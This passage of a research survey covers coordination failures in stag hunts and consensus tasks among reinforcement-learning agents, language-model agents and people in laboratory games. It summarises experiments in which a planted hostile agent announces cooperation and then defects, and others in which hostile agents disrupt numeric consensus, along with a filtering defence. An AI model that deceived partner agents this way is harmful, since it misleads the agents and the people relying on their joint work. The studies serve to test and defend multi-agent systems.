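Another approach keeps the rewards the same and changes how agents respond to them. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) applies learning rules from simple games to games with many steps. One part of the system estimates the long-run value of each combination of actions in each situation. The other part treats those values as the payoffs of a one-step game and applies the chosen rule.

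In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action. It usually chooses the best reply to what the others are doing, and it chooses a worse reply less often the more points that reply gives up. When agents share one reward, the best outcome is the most likely in the long run, including the 11 in the climbing game. But moving from 7 to 11 requires replies that give up 7 points in total compared with the best replies. If each point given up makes a reply ten times less likely, the chance of such a sequence is around one in ten million.

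In a stag hunt with separate rewards, log-linear learning favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. With this learning rule, the interface agents would rewrite, while Tang and colleagues' agents would choose the safe action.

A learning rule that gives each agent a mood, either content or discontented, avoids this. A content agent repeats its last action and very rarely tries another. A discontented agent chooses at random, and is more likely to become content when its reward is high. If the agents' actions affect one another enough, the group spends nearly all its time at the outcome with the highest total reward, which in a stag hunt is everyone joining the hunt. Like the earlier results about populations with rare mistakes, this result applies to the very long run, and training may end well before then.

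### Learned commitments

Zhu and colleagues let agents learn to make agreements. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, each agent chooses its own action freely.

This changes the gradient because an agent can no longer end up joining alone. Suppose two agents with Tang and colleagues' payoffs both propose joining, and both stay safe if there is no agreement. Committing raises an agent's payoff from 1 to 4 if its partner also commits, and makes no difference otherwise. If the partner commits with probability q, the slope is 3q, which is positive for any q above zero, so the threshold falls from 11/12 to 0.

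Zhu and colleagues tested the method on problems where a selfish agent would rather not cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained independently with PPO learned to defect. Agents with the commitment stage learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, but still defected when there was no agreement. In a game where agents contribute to a common fund, groups of two, three, five and ten agreed on joint plans more than 99 per cent of the time.

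Zhu and colleagues gave those groups extra help by penalising proposals during training that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement. They did this because refusing every agreement is still an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by committing to a plan that its partner will reject. The method also relies on an environment that can enforce a plan, and many real settings cannot.

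### The price of the better outcome

A group that learns to act jointly comes to depend on every member. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a stag hunt where two agents move around a grid of 81 squares, collect resources and then meet. Two stag hunters who meet get 4 each, and two hare hunters get 2 each. If a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2.

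At each step, the algorithm computes an equilibrium between the agents instead of letting them learn independently. In this equilibrium, each agent allows for some error and evaluates its actions against a pessimistic forecast of its partner's behaviour. More risk-averse agents use a more pessimistic forecast. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. The threshold for a single meeting is one half, so the agents' attitude to risk could plausibly decide the outcome.

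The researchers then made one partner take a fixed action some of the time, such as always moving in one direction. As this happened more often, pairs that hunted stag lost a large share of their returns, while pairs that hunted hare lost little. Gonzales and colleagues measured each pair against its own undisturbed result, which may make hare hunting look better than it is. A stag-hunting pair that earns 60 would have to lose two thirds of its returns to do as badly as a hare-hunting pair that earns 20 and loses nothing.

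Risk aversion had a clearer benefit in the cooking game Overcooked. When the partner lapsed 30 per cent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their returns. Less risk-averse agents, and agents trained without risk aversion, kept less than 40 per cent.

### A routine, not a freeze

Most of the agents that missed the better outcome in these experiments kept acting, but they foraged, hunted alone or settled for 7 points instead of 11. A lazy agent may stop acting, but its team continues. Trained agents can still deadlock if their environment lets them block each other, as mobile robots do in narrow passages. However, when a safe action earns more reward than standing still, training will tend to make agents take that action instead of remaining deadlocked.

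A suboptimal routine is easy to mistake for success because the reward rises during training and then levels off, as it would if the agents had found the best solution. Testing the agents one at a time does not reveal the problem either, because no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior.

The records of a trained system may contain almost no examples of the better outcome. Wang and colleagues' agents chose at random 30 per cent of the time at the start of training and 1 per cent by the end. If two foraging agents hunt only when they happen to pick hunting at random, they both hunt in about one round in 44 at the start and one in 40,000 by the end.

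A developer can instead change all the agents' behaviour at once by training copies of them on altered rewards until they join, then continuing to train them on the original rewards. If the copies keep joining and earn more than the original group, the original group was stuck in a worse equilibrium. If they drift back to the safe action, either joining was not an equilibrium or the copies started below the threshold. If the developer suspects that one agent is lazy, they can retrain it with a partner whose behaviour is fixed and reward it for what it adds to the team's result.

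## Groups of language-model agents

Agents trained together adjust to one another over thousands of rounds, so whether they coordinate depends largely on what they happened to try during training. Language-model agents usually haven't trained together. Each has general training on text, possibly from a different developer than its partners, and its weights don't change during the task. It uses its prompt and the other agents' messages to work out what game it is in, who else is playing and what they intend.

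Adding a sentence to the prompt may end a stall among language-model agents, which can be much easier than retraining them. In *DPBench*, one model went from deadlocking in every episode to deadlocking in none when only its instructions changed. The influence of prompts also makes experiments harder to interpret, since two conditions often differ by more than the one sentence the researchers meant to change.

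### One word before the hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four agents play a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the four coding agents with the outdated interface. Each agent gets 10 if all four hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three others do so is above 0.3.

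In groups of four different models, the cooperation rate over three rounds was 0 per cent. It rose to 96.7 per cent when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

The zero is less surprising given that, as with the four coding agents, an agent that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not does better to choose the safe option. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family share patterns of behaviour. If the two models in each pair make the same choice, only two choices have to match instead of four.

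The word "stag" made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action. Aumann's argument against cheap talk barely applies here, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them.

The two conditions also differed in their prompts. Agents without messages were asked to think about the risk of coordination failure. Agents with messages were first told to choose a word that would help them coordinate, and then asked whether the words they received signalled an intent to cooperate. Some of the improvement may come from this difference in wording. A control group that read the same instructions but received meaningless words would help to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the messages. Both prompts also name the stag hunt, so the agents may have been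 recalling textbook discussions of it.

All four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) date from 2024. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, but on a public goods game instead of the stag hunt. In that game, four agents each choose how many of their 20 tokens to put in a common pot, and can then pay to punish each other. The researchers multiplied the pot by 4 and divided it equally, so each agent got back every token it contributed. Messages raised the cooperation rate from 0 to 100 per cent, but agents risked only punishment by contributing, so the result is weak evidence about how messages affect cooperation in a stag hunt.

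Communication can also lower a group's payoffs. When the researchers multiplied the pot by only 1.6, an agent got back 0.4 of each token it contributed. Among the original four models, messages in this game raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the maximum, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Agents that announced their cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

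### When a sender lies

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, made one agent in the four-player stag hunt hostile. It always broadcasts "stag" and then hunts hare, so the group cannot succeed, and the useful measure is how often the three honest agents hunted stag. They did so 98 per cent of the time in the first of five rounds, 43 per cent in the second, and between 27 and 43 per cent in the last three.

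Because one agent was certain to hunt hare, hare was the best reply and no better joint outcome was available, so the agents that switched to hare were not stalling. Qwen and Llama agents often made the mistake of continuing to hunt stag, and earned an average of 0.45 per round. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents, which usually switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal, earned an average of 2.42.

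A real stall occurred in another version, in which the hostile agent hunted hare only half the time. If the three honest agents had all kept hunting stag, they would have averaged 5 each per round, compared with 3 for hare. But stag offers an agent a higher expected payoff only if it estimates that each of the other two is more than 77 per cent likely to keep hunting stag. The honest agents' rate of stag hunting fell from 97 per cent in the first round to 48 per cent in the fourth and fifth. They averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they would have received by all hunting hare from the start.

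El Mir and colleagues classify models as "defection-prone" or "cooperation-persistent" according to how often they switch permanently to defection after a betrayal. Most models kept their type when the researchers changed the other members of the group, but some switched less often in larger groups. GPT-4o switched permanently in every trial with groups of four, but in fewer than half of the trials with groups of five and six. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, did so in all 17 trials with a group of four and in 8 of 14 with a group of six.

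### Hearing only some of the others

El Mir and colleagues also limited who could see whose messages, this time without a hostile agent. In a ring, each agent saw the words of only two of the other three. In a star, one central agent saw every word and the rest saw only the central agent's. The researchers sometimes explained the limit in the prompt and sometimes applied it without telling the agents.

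| Who sees the messages | All four hunt stag, agents informed | All four hunt stag, agents not informed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents that weren't told about the limit lost just as much information, so that loss can't explain the collapse in the ring. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents told about the limit begin to worry about the intentions of agents whose messages they can't receive.

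The muddy children puzzle suggests a further reason. When everyone hears a word and knows that everyone else hears it too, this comes close to creating common knowledge. An agent that knows it is in a ring may hear "stag" from both neighbours and still wonder what they have heard. An agent that doesn't know about the ring wrongly assumes that it has heard everybody and that everybody else has too. In this experiment the mistake was harmless, because the agents it couldn't hear were also willing.

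The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the limit, because the uninformed agents' prompt also left out the number of players. In the top row, everyone saw every message in both versions, but the success rates still differed by 30 points, so this or some other change in the wording mattered. The gap in the ring is 95 points, so knowing about the limit probably matters as well. Hiding the limit would still be a poor remedy in practice, because an agent that doesn't know it has missed a message will also join when the missing message was a refusal.

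### Games with different thresholds

Two larger studies used two-player stag hunts. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, two of them stag hunts. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 pairs of agents through four games, with and without messages.

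The payoffs differ enough to change which choice is sensible. In Affonso's standard version, two joiners get 4 each, two safe players get 2 each, and in a mismatch the joiner gets 0 and the safe player 3. The threshold belief p* is therefore (2 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)), or 2/3. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Game | Both join | Safe, partner joins | Both safe | Joins alone | p* | Risk-dominant choice |
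|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso, standard | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Affonso, risky | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 | Safe |
| Lorè and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | Join |

An agent that thinks its partner is as likely to join as not should choose the safe option in Affonso's games but join in the game of Lorè and colleagues. A model could therefore join rarely in the first study and often in the second without being inconsistent. The four-player game is harder to classify, because its risk-dominant choice depends on which of the two standard definitions of risk dominance is used.

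Readers can't tell from Affonso's published scores whether agents stalled. The "coordination rate" is the share of rounds in which two players make matching choices, so in a stag hunt, a pair that always plays safe gets the same perfect score as a pair that always joins. The rate also pools the stag hunts with other games, including matching pennies, where one player wins by not matching. The models' rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

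The nine frontier models in the study, which include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not play each other. In the stag hunts they played simple programs, such as one that always picks the same option, with one trial for each combination. This setup tests whether a model can adapt to a predictable partner, but it does not test whether two such models would wait for each other. Developers have since released newer models than those tested.

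Affonso's clearest finding is that cooperation rates in ten other games, mainly prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between versions from the same developer, falling from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. If behaviour in stag hunts varies as much, an agent's experience with a partner could become useless for predicting the partner's behaviour when the partner's operator upgrades the model.

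### Joining every other round

Lorè and colleagues measured how often pairs joined. Their agents played ten rounds without knowing how long the game would last. The prompt showed the payoffs but didn't name the game. In half of the pairs, each agent sent its partner one sentence every round before either agent acted.

In the stag hunt, messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents joined from 55.9 to 82.5 per cent and lowered the share in which both stayed safe from 14.6 to 4.2 per cent. The study's main measure was switching, which is how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. It fell by 38.7 percentage points. A low switching rate shows only that an agent repeats its action, so an agent that never joins scores as well as one that always does.

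The averages hide a sharp split between the four models.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Joining without messages | Joining with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 10% | 48% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 81% | 15% | 57% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 12% | 91% | 92% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25% | 25% | 87% | 86% |

Nearly all the improvement came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 88 per cent of Qwen agents and 66 per cent of Granite agents changed their action after every round. They did the same in a game called Harmony, where joining gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so fear of joining alone doesn't explain the switching. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would fit the pattern, although they did not test for it. Gemma and Falcon did not switch in this way. They joined about nine times in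 ten even without messages, as one might expect in an easy stag hunt, and messages made little difference.

A further experiment suggests that the messages worked only partly because of their content. The researchers took recorded games, changed only the latest message and calculated how much each model would switch. Averaged over all four games, a real message from the partner lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences about the colour of the sky and the grass lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences lowered it by 4.8 points and the real message by 4.4. But when the researchers presented the unrelated sentences as coming from the partner, every model switched more than with no message.

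The rise in joining doesn't settle the old dispute about cheap talk. In this game, a player who plays safe gets 3 if its partner joins and 1 if not, so by Aumann's argument a promise to join carries no information. Partners may still have learned something from the promises, or the extra text may have broken a habit of alternating. When the prompt described the stag hunt as a social or team situation, Gemma switched more with messages than without.

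These models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Lorè and colleagues left out models trained for long reasoning. Larger models may well not alternate.

### Bad advice from earlier games

Trained agents can get stuck because they have only played with partners that choose the safe option. In another experiment, Madmoun and Lahlou found that written lessons can have a similar effect on language-model agents. The agents played ten rounds of the public goods game with the pot multiplied by 1.6. Some groups first played a series of shorter games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson of a few sentences, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts.

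Groups that went straight to the final game earned an average of 212 tokens per agent, compared with 154 for groups that had played the full series with lessons. One of the lessons recommended defecting from the first round, which was reasonable advice for a game of three rounds. In the first round of the longer game, an agent cited the earlier lessons as its reason to defect.

The researchers then repeated the series with neutral lessons, such as advice to consider the options carefully. These groups earned 251 tokens, so the content of the original lessons caused the damage, not the experience of playing the earlier games. Agents given the original lessons reasoned pessimistically about the others in 62 per cent of their explanations, compared with under 5 per cent for agents given the neutral ones.

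The same thing could plausibly happen in a stag hunt, although this game is not one, since an agent always earns more in a single round by keeping its tokens. If coding agents keep notes between projects, a note that "the other side never rewrites" could push an agent below its threshold for cooperating, even with a partner that would have been willing to rewrite. Such a note is at least easier to find and delete than a habit stored in a network's weights.

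### Agreeing on a number

Groups can also fail to decide when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read all other proposals and voted to stop or continue. A game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A consensus was valid if all agents held the same number and at least one had started with it.

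In 600 runs without hostile agents, only 41.6 per cent reached a valid consensus. Most of the others timed out rather than agreeing on an invalid value, so liveness failed much more often than safety. The agents had no preference about which number was chosen, and the impossibility theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson does not explain the failures, because all messages arrived and no agent crashed.

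| Runs without hostile agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Four agents, both models | 46.6% |
| Sixteen agents, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt says hostile agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |

The agents could solve the task with a simple rule in which each proposes its own number in the first round and switches to the lowest number on the list in the second. Since they all see the same list, they would all make the same choice. The prompt lacked this rule and instead had agents look at what most of the others were proposing. With four agents, the starting numbers are all different about nine times in ten, so there is usually no majority to follow at first. This is a stall with no common decision, like the one over formats X and Y.

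The agents also had to notice when they had agreed. A group whose numbers match keeps going until enough members vote to stop, and an agent that suspects a hidden opponent may keep checking instead. This could be one reason why merely mentioning hostile agents did harm. The mention also roughly doubled the time groups needed to converge.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four actual hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one hostile agent made success much rarer. The groups again mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a corrupted number.

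Both models are small and come from one family, and the gap between them is over 50 points, so current large models may not fail this often. The experiment does show that a group made up entirely of cooperative agents can fail to reach a decision, even with perfect communication and no conflict of interest.

### A filter that does the coordinating

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a remedy from classical distributed computing on a similar task. In theory, if all agents can communicate with each other, some protocol guarantees agreement as long as fewer than a third of them are hostile. With 15 honest agents, that allows up to seven hostile ones. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable protocol exists, and agents given a general instruction to converge may not be using one. Copies of Llama 3.2 3B often failed well below the limit. With six hostile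 agents, they did not agree in any of the 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The remedy is a program that filters the latest proposals before each agent sees them. If there are n hostile agents, it removes the n highest and n lowest proposals. With this filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run.

The filter also helped when no agent was hostile. Removing six numbers from each end of the list raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. With 15 agents, this leaves only two or three numbers from the middle, and every agent sees roughly the same ones. The agents then only have to choose within a narrow range, so much of the coordination comes from the filtering.

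Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent, and the experiment used a single, very small model. The hostile agents also pushed their numbers towards the extremes, where the filter removes them. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer opponent could stay within the range of the honest agents' numbers. On a network where agents heard only some of the others, groups with a few hostile members agreed fairly reliably even without the filter, and the filter added little.

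A harder problem is that the method needs proposals that can be ordered from low to high. Two designs for an interface have no middle value, and a mixture of them may be worse than either. For such choices, a fixed rule like "use the design of the lowest-numbered agent" would be simpler, as long as that agent is honest and still running.

### Which failures of shared work are stalls?

Groups of language-model agents working on a real task can fail in many ways that don't involve waiting. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts their failures into 14 types. Two of them fit the description of a livelock fairly well: agents repeat steps they have already completed, or don't recognise that the task is finished. Two others, withholding information and failing to ask for clarification, can cause a stall, but only if an agent waits for the missing information instead of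 guessing.

Most of the remaining types are ordinary errors, such as disobeying the task's specification or checking the result badly. Ending the task too early is closer to the opposite of a stall, as are the outdated interfaces and incompatible changes in *CooperBench*, where agents went ahead when they should have waited or asked. Locks on the shared files would prevent some of these errors but would also make circular waiting possible.

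Agents can repeat a step for reasons other than a coordination failure. If a project's log shows forty messages and no change to the code, the agents may be unable to agree on a format, or one of them may have lost track of the task. Giving the whole task to a single agent helps to distinguish the two. If that agent loops in the same way, the cause is probably not coordination.

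## How people negotiate their way out, and where they too get stuck

People get stuck in many of the same games as language-model agents, even when real money is at stake. Economists have studied these games in the laboratory since the 1980s, first without letting players talk and later with messages, managers and contracts.

### When nobody may talk

One of the clearest failures comes from the minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7. They earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7, but only $0.70 if they all chose 1.

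In the first round, 31 per cent of the players chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1, but by the tenth round 72 per cent chose 1. Choosing one number higher gains a player 10 cents if everyone else goes at least that high and loses 10 cents otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will do so is above one half. In a group of fifteen, if players choose independently, each of the other fourteen must then be about 95 per cent likely to go that high. Most pairs who stayed together, however, reached 7.

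People in two-player stag hunts respond to the threshold too, but not only to it. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 people and ran a new one. In its main version, 70 students played sixteen stag hunts side by side for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. Players always got 90 points each if both joined and 60 each if both played safe, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied between games. Seven of the sixteen games show the pattern.

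| Payoff for joining alone | Payoff for staying safe if the partner joins | Threshold p* | Joined in round 1 | Joined in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 40 | 45 | 0.31 | 84% | 96% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 30 | 65 | 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 85 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

The coding agents' threshold of 0.3 is close to the one in the second row, so people in their position would nearly all learn to rewrite. But half the players joined at a threshold of 0.80, where a player who joined alone lost only 20 points. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, joining rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another, so a group's early history also matters.

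Students who played only one game joined more often than those who played all sixteen, even with a threshold of 0.62. Paying students in a way that should remove any dislike of gambling made little difference, which suggests their doubts were about the partner.

Some people are also more willing to cooperate than others. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag in a stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in games that repeat indefinitely. A group of strangers may therefore include a few people who will try to cooperate first.

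### What a message adds

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had pairs of people play a stag hunt. Two joiners got 1,000 points each, a safe player always got 800, and a lone joiner got nothing, so joining had the higher expected score only if the partner was more than 80% likely to join. Without messages, nearly everyone learned to play safe. When one player in each pair could announce a choice beforehand, both joined about half the time. When both players could, both joined about nine times in ten. A likely reason for the difference is that a player who only sends a message doesn't know whether the partner believed it.

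An earlier experiment by the same researchers used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. One-way messages worked very well because the receiver went along with the sender. Two-way messages helped much less, since both players often announced their own favourite. The two coding agents would have the same trouble if each preferred its own format.

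Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument that a promise to join is worthless if the sender wants the partner to join regardless. People who sent the message before choosing mostly kept their word, and their partners mostly believed them. When senders chose first and then wrote the message, coordination was much poorer. Aumann's argument assumes a sender who has already decided to play safe, so it fits this second order better. A language model that chooses an action in its private reasoning before writing to its partner may resemble the senders who chose first, though the experiment didn't test this.

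Messages also help larger groups coordinate. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-play Communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine play the minimum-effort game, with each person first announcing a number to everyone. The groups often converged quickly on the best equilibrium, even though the announcements weren't binding.

### Recovering from a bad start

Once a group has settled on low effort, its members have evidence that the others won't match them if they try harder. Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied this in *A Change Would Do You Good*, using groups of four "employees". Each unit of effort cost an employee 5 points, and everyone received a bonus of 6 points for each unit of the group's lowest effort. An employee who raised their effort therefore gained 1 point per unit if the others matched it and lost 5 if they did not, so on average they gained only if the chance of a match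 was above 5/6. Most groups fell to the lowest effort level.

The researchers then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points, which lowered the threshold to 0.63, 0.50 or 0.36. Effort rose, but the large increases worked no better than the small ones. When the bonus later fell, groups that had recovered mostly kept up their effort. The threshold alone can't explain either result. An increase that everyone sees at once may also work as a shared signal to try again, and after a few good rounds the employees have new evidence about one another.

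In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2007) gave each group a manager who could raise the bonus and send messages to the employees. The messages did more than the bonus to end the coordination failure. The most effective managers asked for a specific, high level of effort, pointed out that everyone would gain, and noted that the pay was good.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that some large groups avoided a bad start by growing slowly. Groups that started with twelve members failed to coordinate on high numbers, as groups that size usually do. Other groups started as pairs and gradually added members who knew the group's history, and some of these were still choosing high numbers when they reached twelve.

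The threshold helps to explain why. Suppose it is one half and each established member is 99 per cent likely to keep making a high effort. When a twelfth member arrives, an established member needs the newcomer to be only about 55 per cent likely to do the same. If all twelve were strangers, each member would need every one of the other eleven to be about 94 per cent likely to make a high effort. For coding agents, the equivalent would be to convert two parts of the program first and show each new agent the record before it joins.

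### What negotiation adds

The messages in most of these experiments only announce an action. People who negotiate can do at least four other things:

- *Make counter-offers.* An agent that rejects "let's both rewrite on Friday" can answer "Monday, if you send me the specification first". This tells its partner what stands in the way, which a plain refusal does not. The concessions in Yolum and Singh's trading protocol are a formal version of this.
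- *Assign roles.* If the agent that starts has to design the format and ends with 6 while the follower gets 10, they can agree who starts, or toss a coin. That also settles which of two equally good formats to use.
- *Pay each other.* The starter can ask for 2 points, so that each ends with 8. Unlike the gifts in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which an agent received whether it hunted or foraged, this payment depends on the act.
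- *Arrange enforcement.* They can sign a contract, leave a deposit or give a third party the power to punish.

A payment can also persuade an agent that would otherwise lose by joining. Suppose patching is worth 3 points to the first agent and 12 to the second, while a joint rewrite is worth 10 to each. The rewrite raises the total from 15 to 20, but the second agent loses 2. If the first agent pays it 3 to join the rewrite, they end with 7 and 13, and both are better off than with patching.

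### Threshold pledges

A threshold pledge, or assurance contract, turns many separate promises into one decision. Each person promises to contribute if enough others promise too, and otherwise nobody owes anything. Suppose ten coding agents can switch to the new format once eight have converted. Each can sign a pledge that says "I will rewrite if at least eight of us sign". An agent that signs gets the following:

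| | At least seven others sign | Fewer than seven others sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent signs** | 10 | 3 |
| **Agent does not sign** | 3 | 3 |
| **Agent signs, with a bonus for failed pledges** | 10 | 4 |

Signing never leaves an agent worse off, so the threshold belief falls to zero. But nobody signing is still an equilibrium, as with Zhu and colleagues' learned commitments. To fix this, Tabarrok (1998) proposed in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* that the organiser promise to pay every signer a small bonus if the pledge fails. With a bonus of 1, signing is better whatever the others do. The organiser then pays nothing if everyone signs, and 7 points if the pledge falls just short.

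In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested refund bonuses in a laboratory version of crowdfunding. More projects reached their targets with the bonuses, even when only early contributors could get one.

Pledges are harder to secure when people who don't sign also benefit. Suppose that once eight agents have converted, the other two get 12 each without doing any work. An agent that expects eight others to sign prefers not to, so the agents hold out to be among those two. Requiring all ten signatures removes this incentive, because the project then fails if any agent refuses, but it also makes the pledge as fragile as a rewrite that every agent must join.

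In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) studied a similar scheme, in which people get their money back if the total falls short. They proved that the group funds a project that is worth its cost, if one ignores equilibria that rest on implausible behaviour. Their model assumes that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, which is rarely true of real groups.

### Committees and first movers

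Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared committees, which talk until everyone agrees, with markets, where someone moves first and hopes the rest follow. In their model, committees reached a common standard more often but more slowly, and still did better after accounting for the delay.

A version with the coding agents shows how this works. Suppose the first agent gets 10 if both build format X and 6 if both build Y, the second gets the reverse, and different formats bring 0. Each round of delay takes 10 per cent off the eventual payoff. On a committee, each agent either insists on its own format or gives way, and they try again until exactly one gives way. Without a committee, each agent either builds its own format for good or waits, and an agent that waited copies a partner that has built. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same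 fixed probabilities every round, the results are:

| | Committee | Unilateral moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent insists, or builds, in a given round | 87% | 46% |
| Chance of ending with one format | 100% | 70% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Expected payoff for each agent | 5.9 | 5.4 |

The agents that move alone finish sooner, but 30 per cent of the time both build at once and end up with different formats. Farrell and Saloner also found that a committee does better still if its members are free to break off and move alone, because that possibility gives the others a reason to settle.

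Neither method does very well. An agent that accepted the other's format at once would get 6, and a coin toss would average 8 for each agent. The shortfall arises because each agent holds out for its own preferred format.

### Where bargaining fails

Negotiators can also miss a deal because neither knows what it is worth to the other. Suppose one agent could do the whole rewrite for a fee. Its cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, as is the value of the result to its partner, and each agent knows only its own number. The seller has a reason to overstate the cost and the buyer to understate the value, so they sometimes fail to agree on a deal that would help both.

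If the buyer pays the seller's stated cost and the seller receives the buyer's stated value, neither can improve its own price by lying. But if the cost is 4 and the value is 7, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 7, so someone else has to supply the missing 3.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this difficulty is general. When the possible costs and values overlap as they do here, no voluntary procedure without outside money completes every worthwhile trade. In this example, the best procedure completes a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 2.5. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gains.

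When an agreement needs everyone's consent, each member can demand a share of the others' gains in return for signing. Suppose ten agents would each gain 7 points from a joint rewrite that needs all of them, and nine have signed. The tenth could demand up to 63 points, the others' entire gain. Each agent would therefore like to sign last, even though all ten want the rewrite.

Delay can also be a bargaining tactic, since a negotiator who can afford to wait may get a better price. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) found that people in laboratory negotiations reached many of their agreements just before the deadline. A deadline forces a decision, but a pair that leaves its final offers that late can easily run out of time.

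Language models seem to bargain differently from people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that calculate expected gains in the same trading game. The programs often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received. Total gains could still look similar.

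In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Language-model buyers all anchored at the seller's lowest acceptable price of $225,000, and some language-model sellers revealed their limit early, despite instructions not to. An agent that reveals its limit removes some of the uncertainty that makes bargaining fail, but it risks a worse price. Its owner therefore has a reason to train it to be more secretive, and agents trained that way may miss more deals.

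### People and language models in the same game

The closest comparison so far comes from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In each round, every player chose between two identical roads without talking to the others. A road took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of players using it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes.

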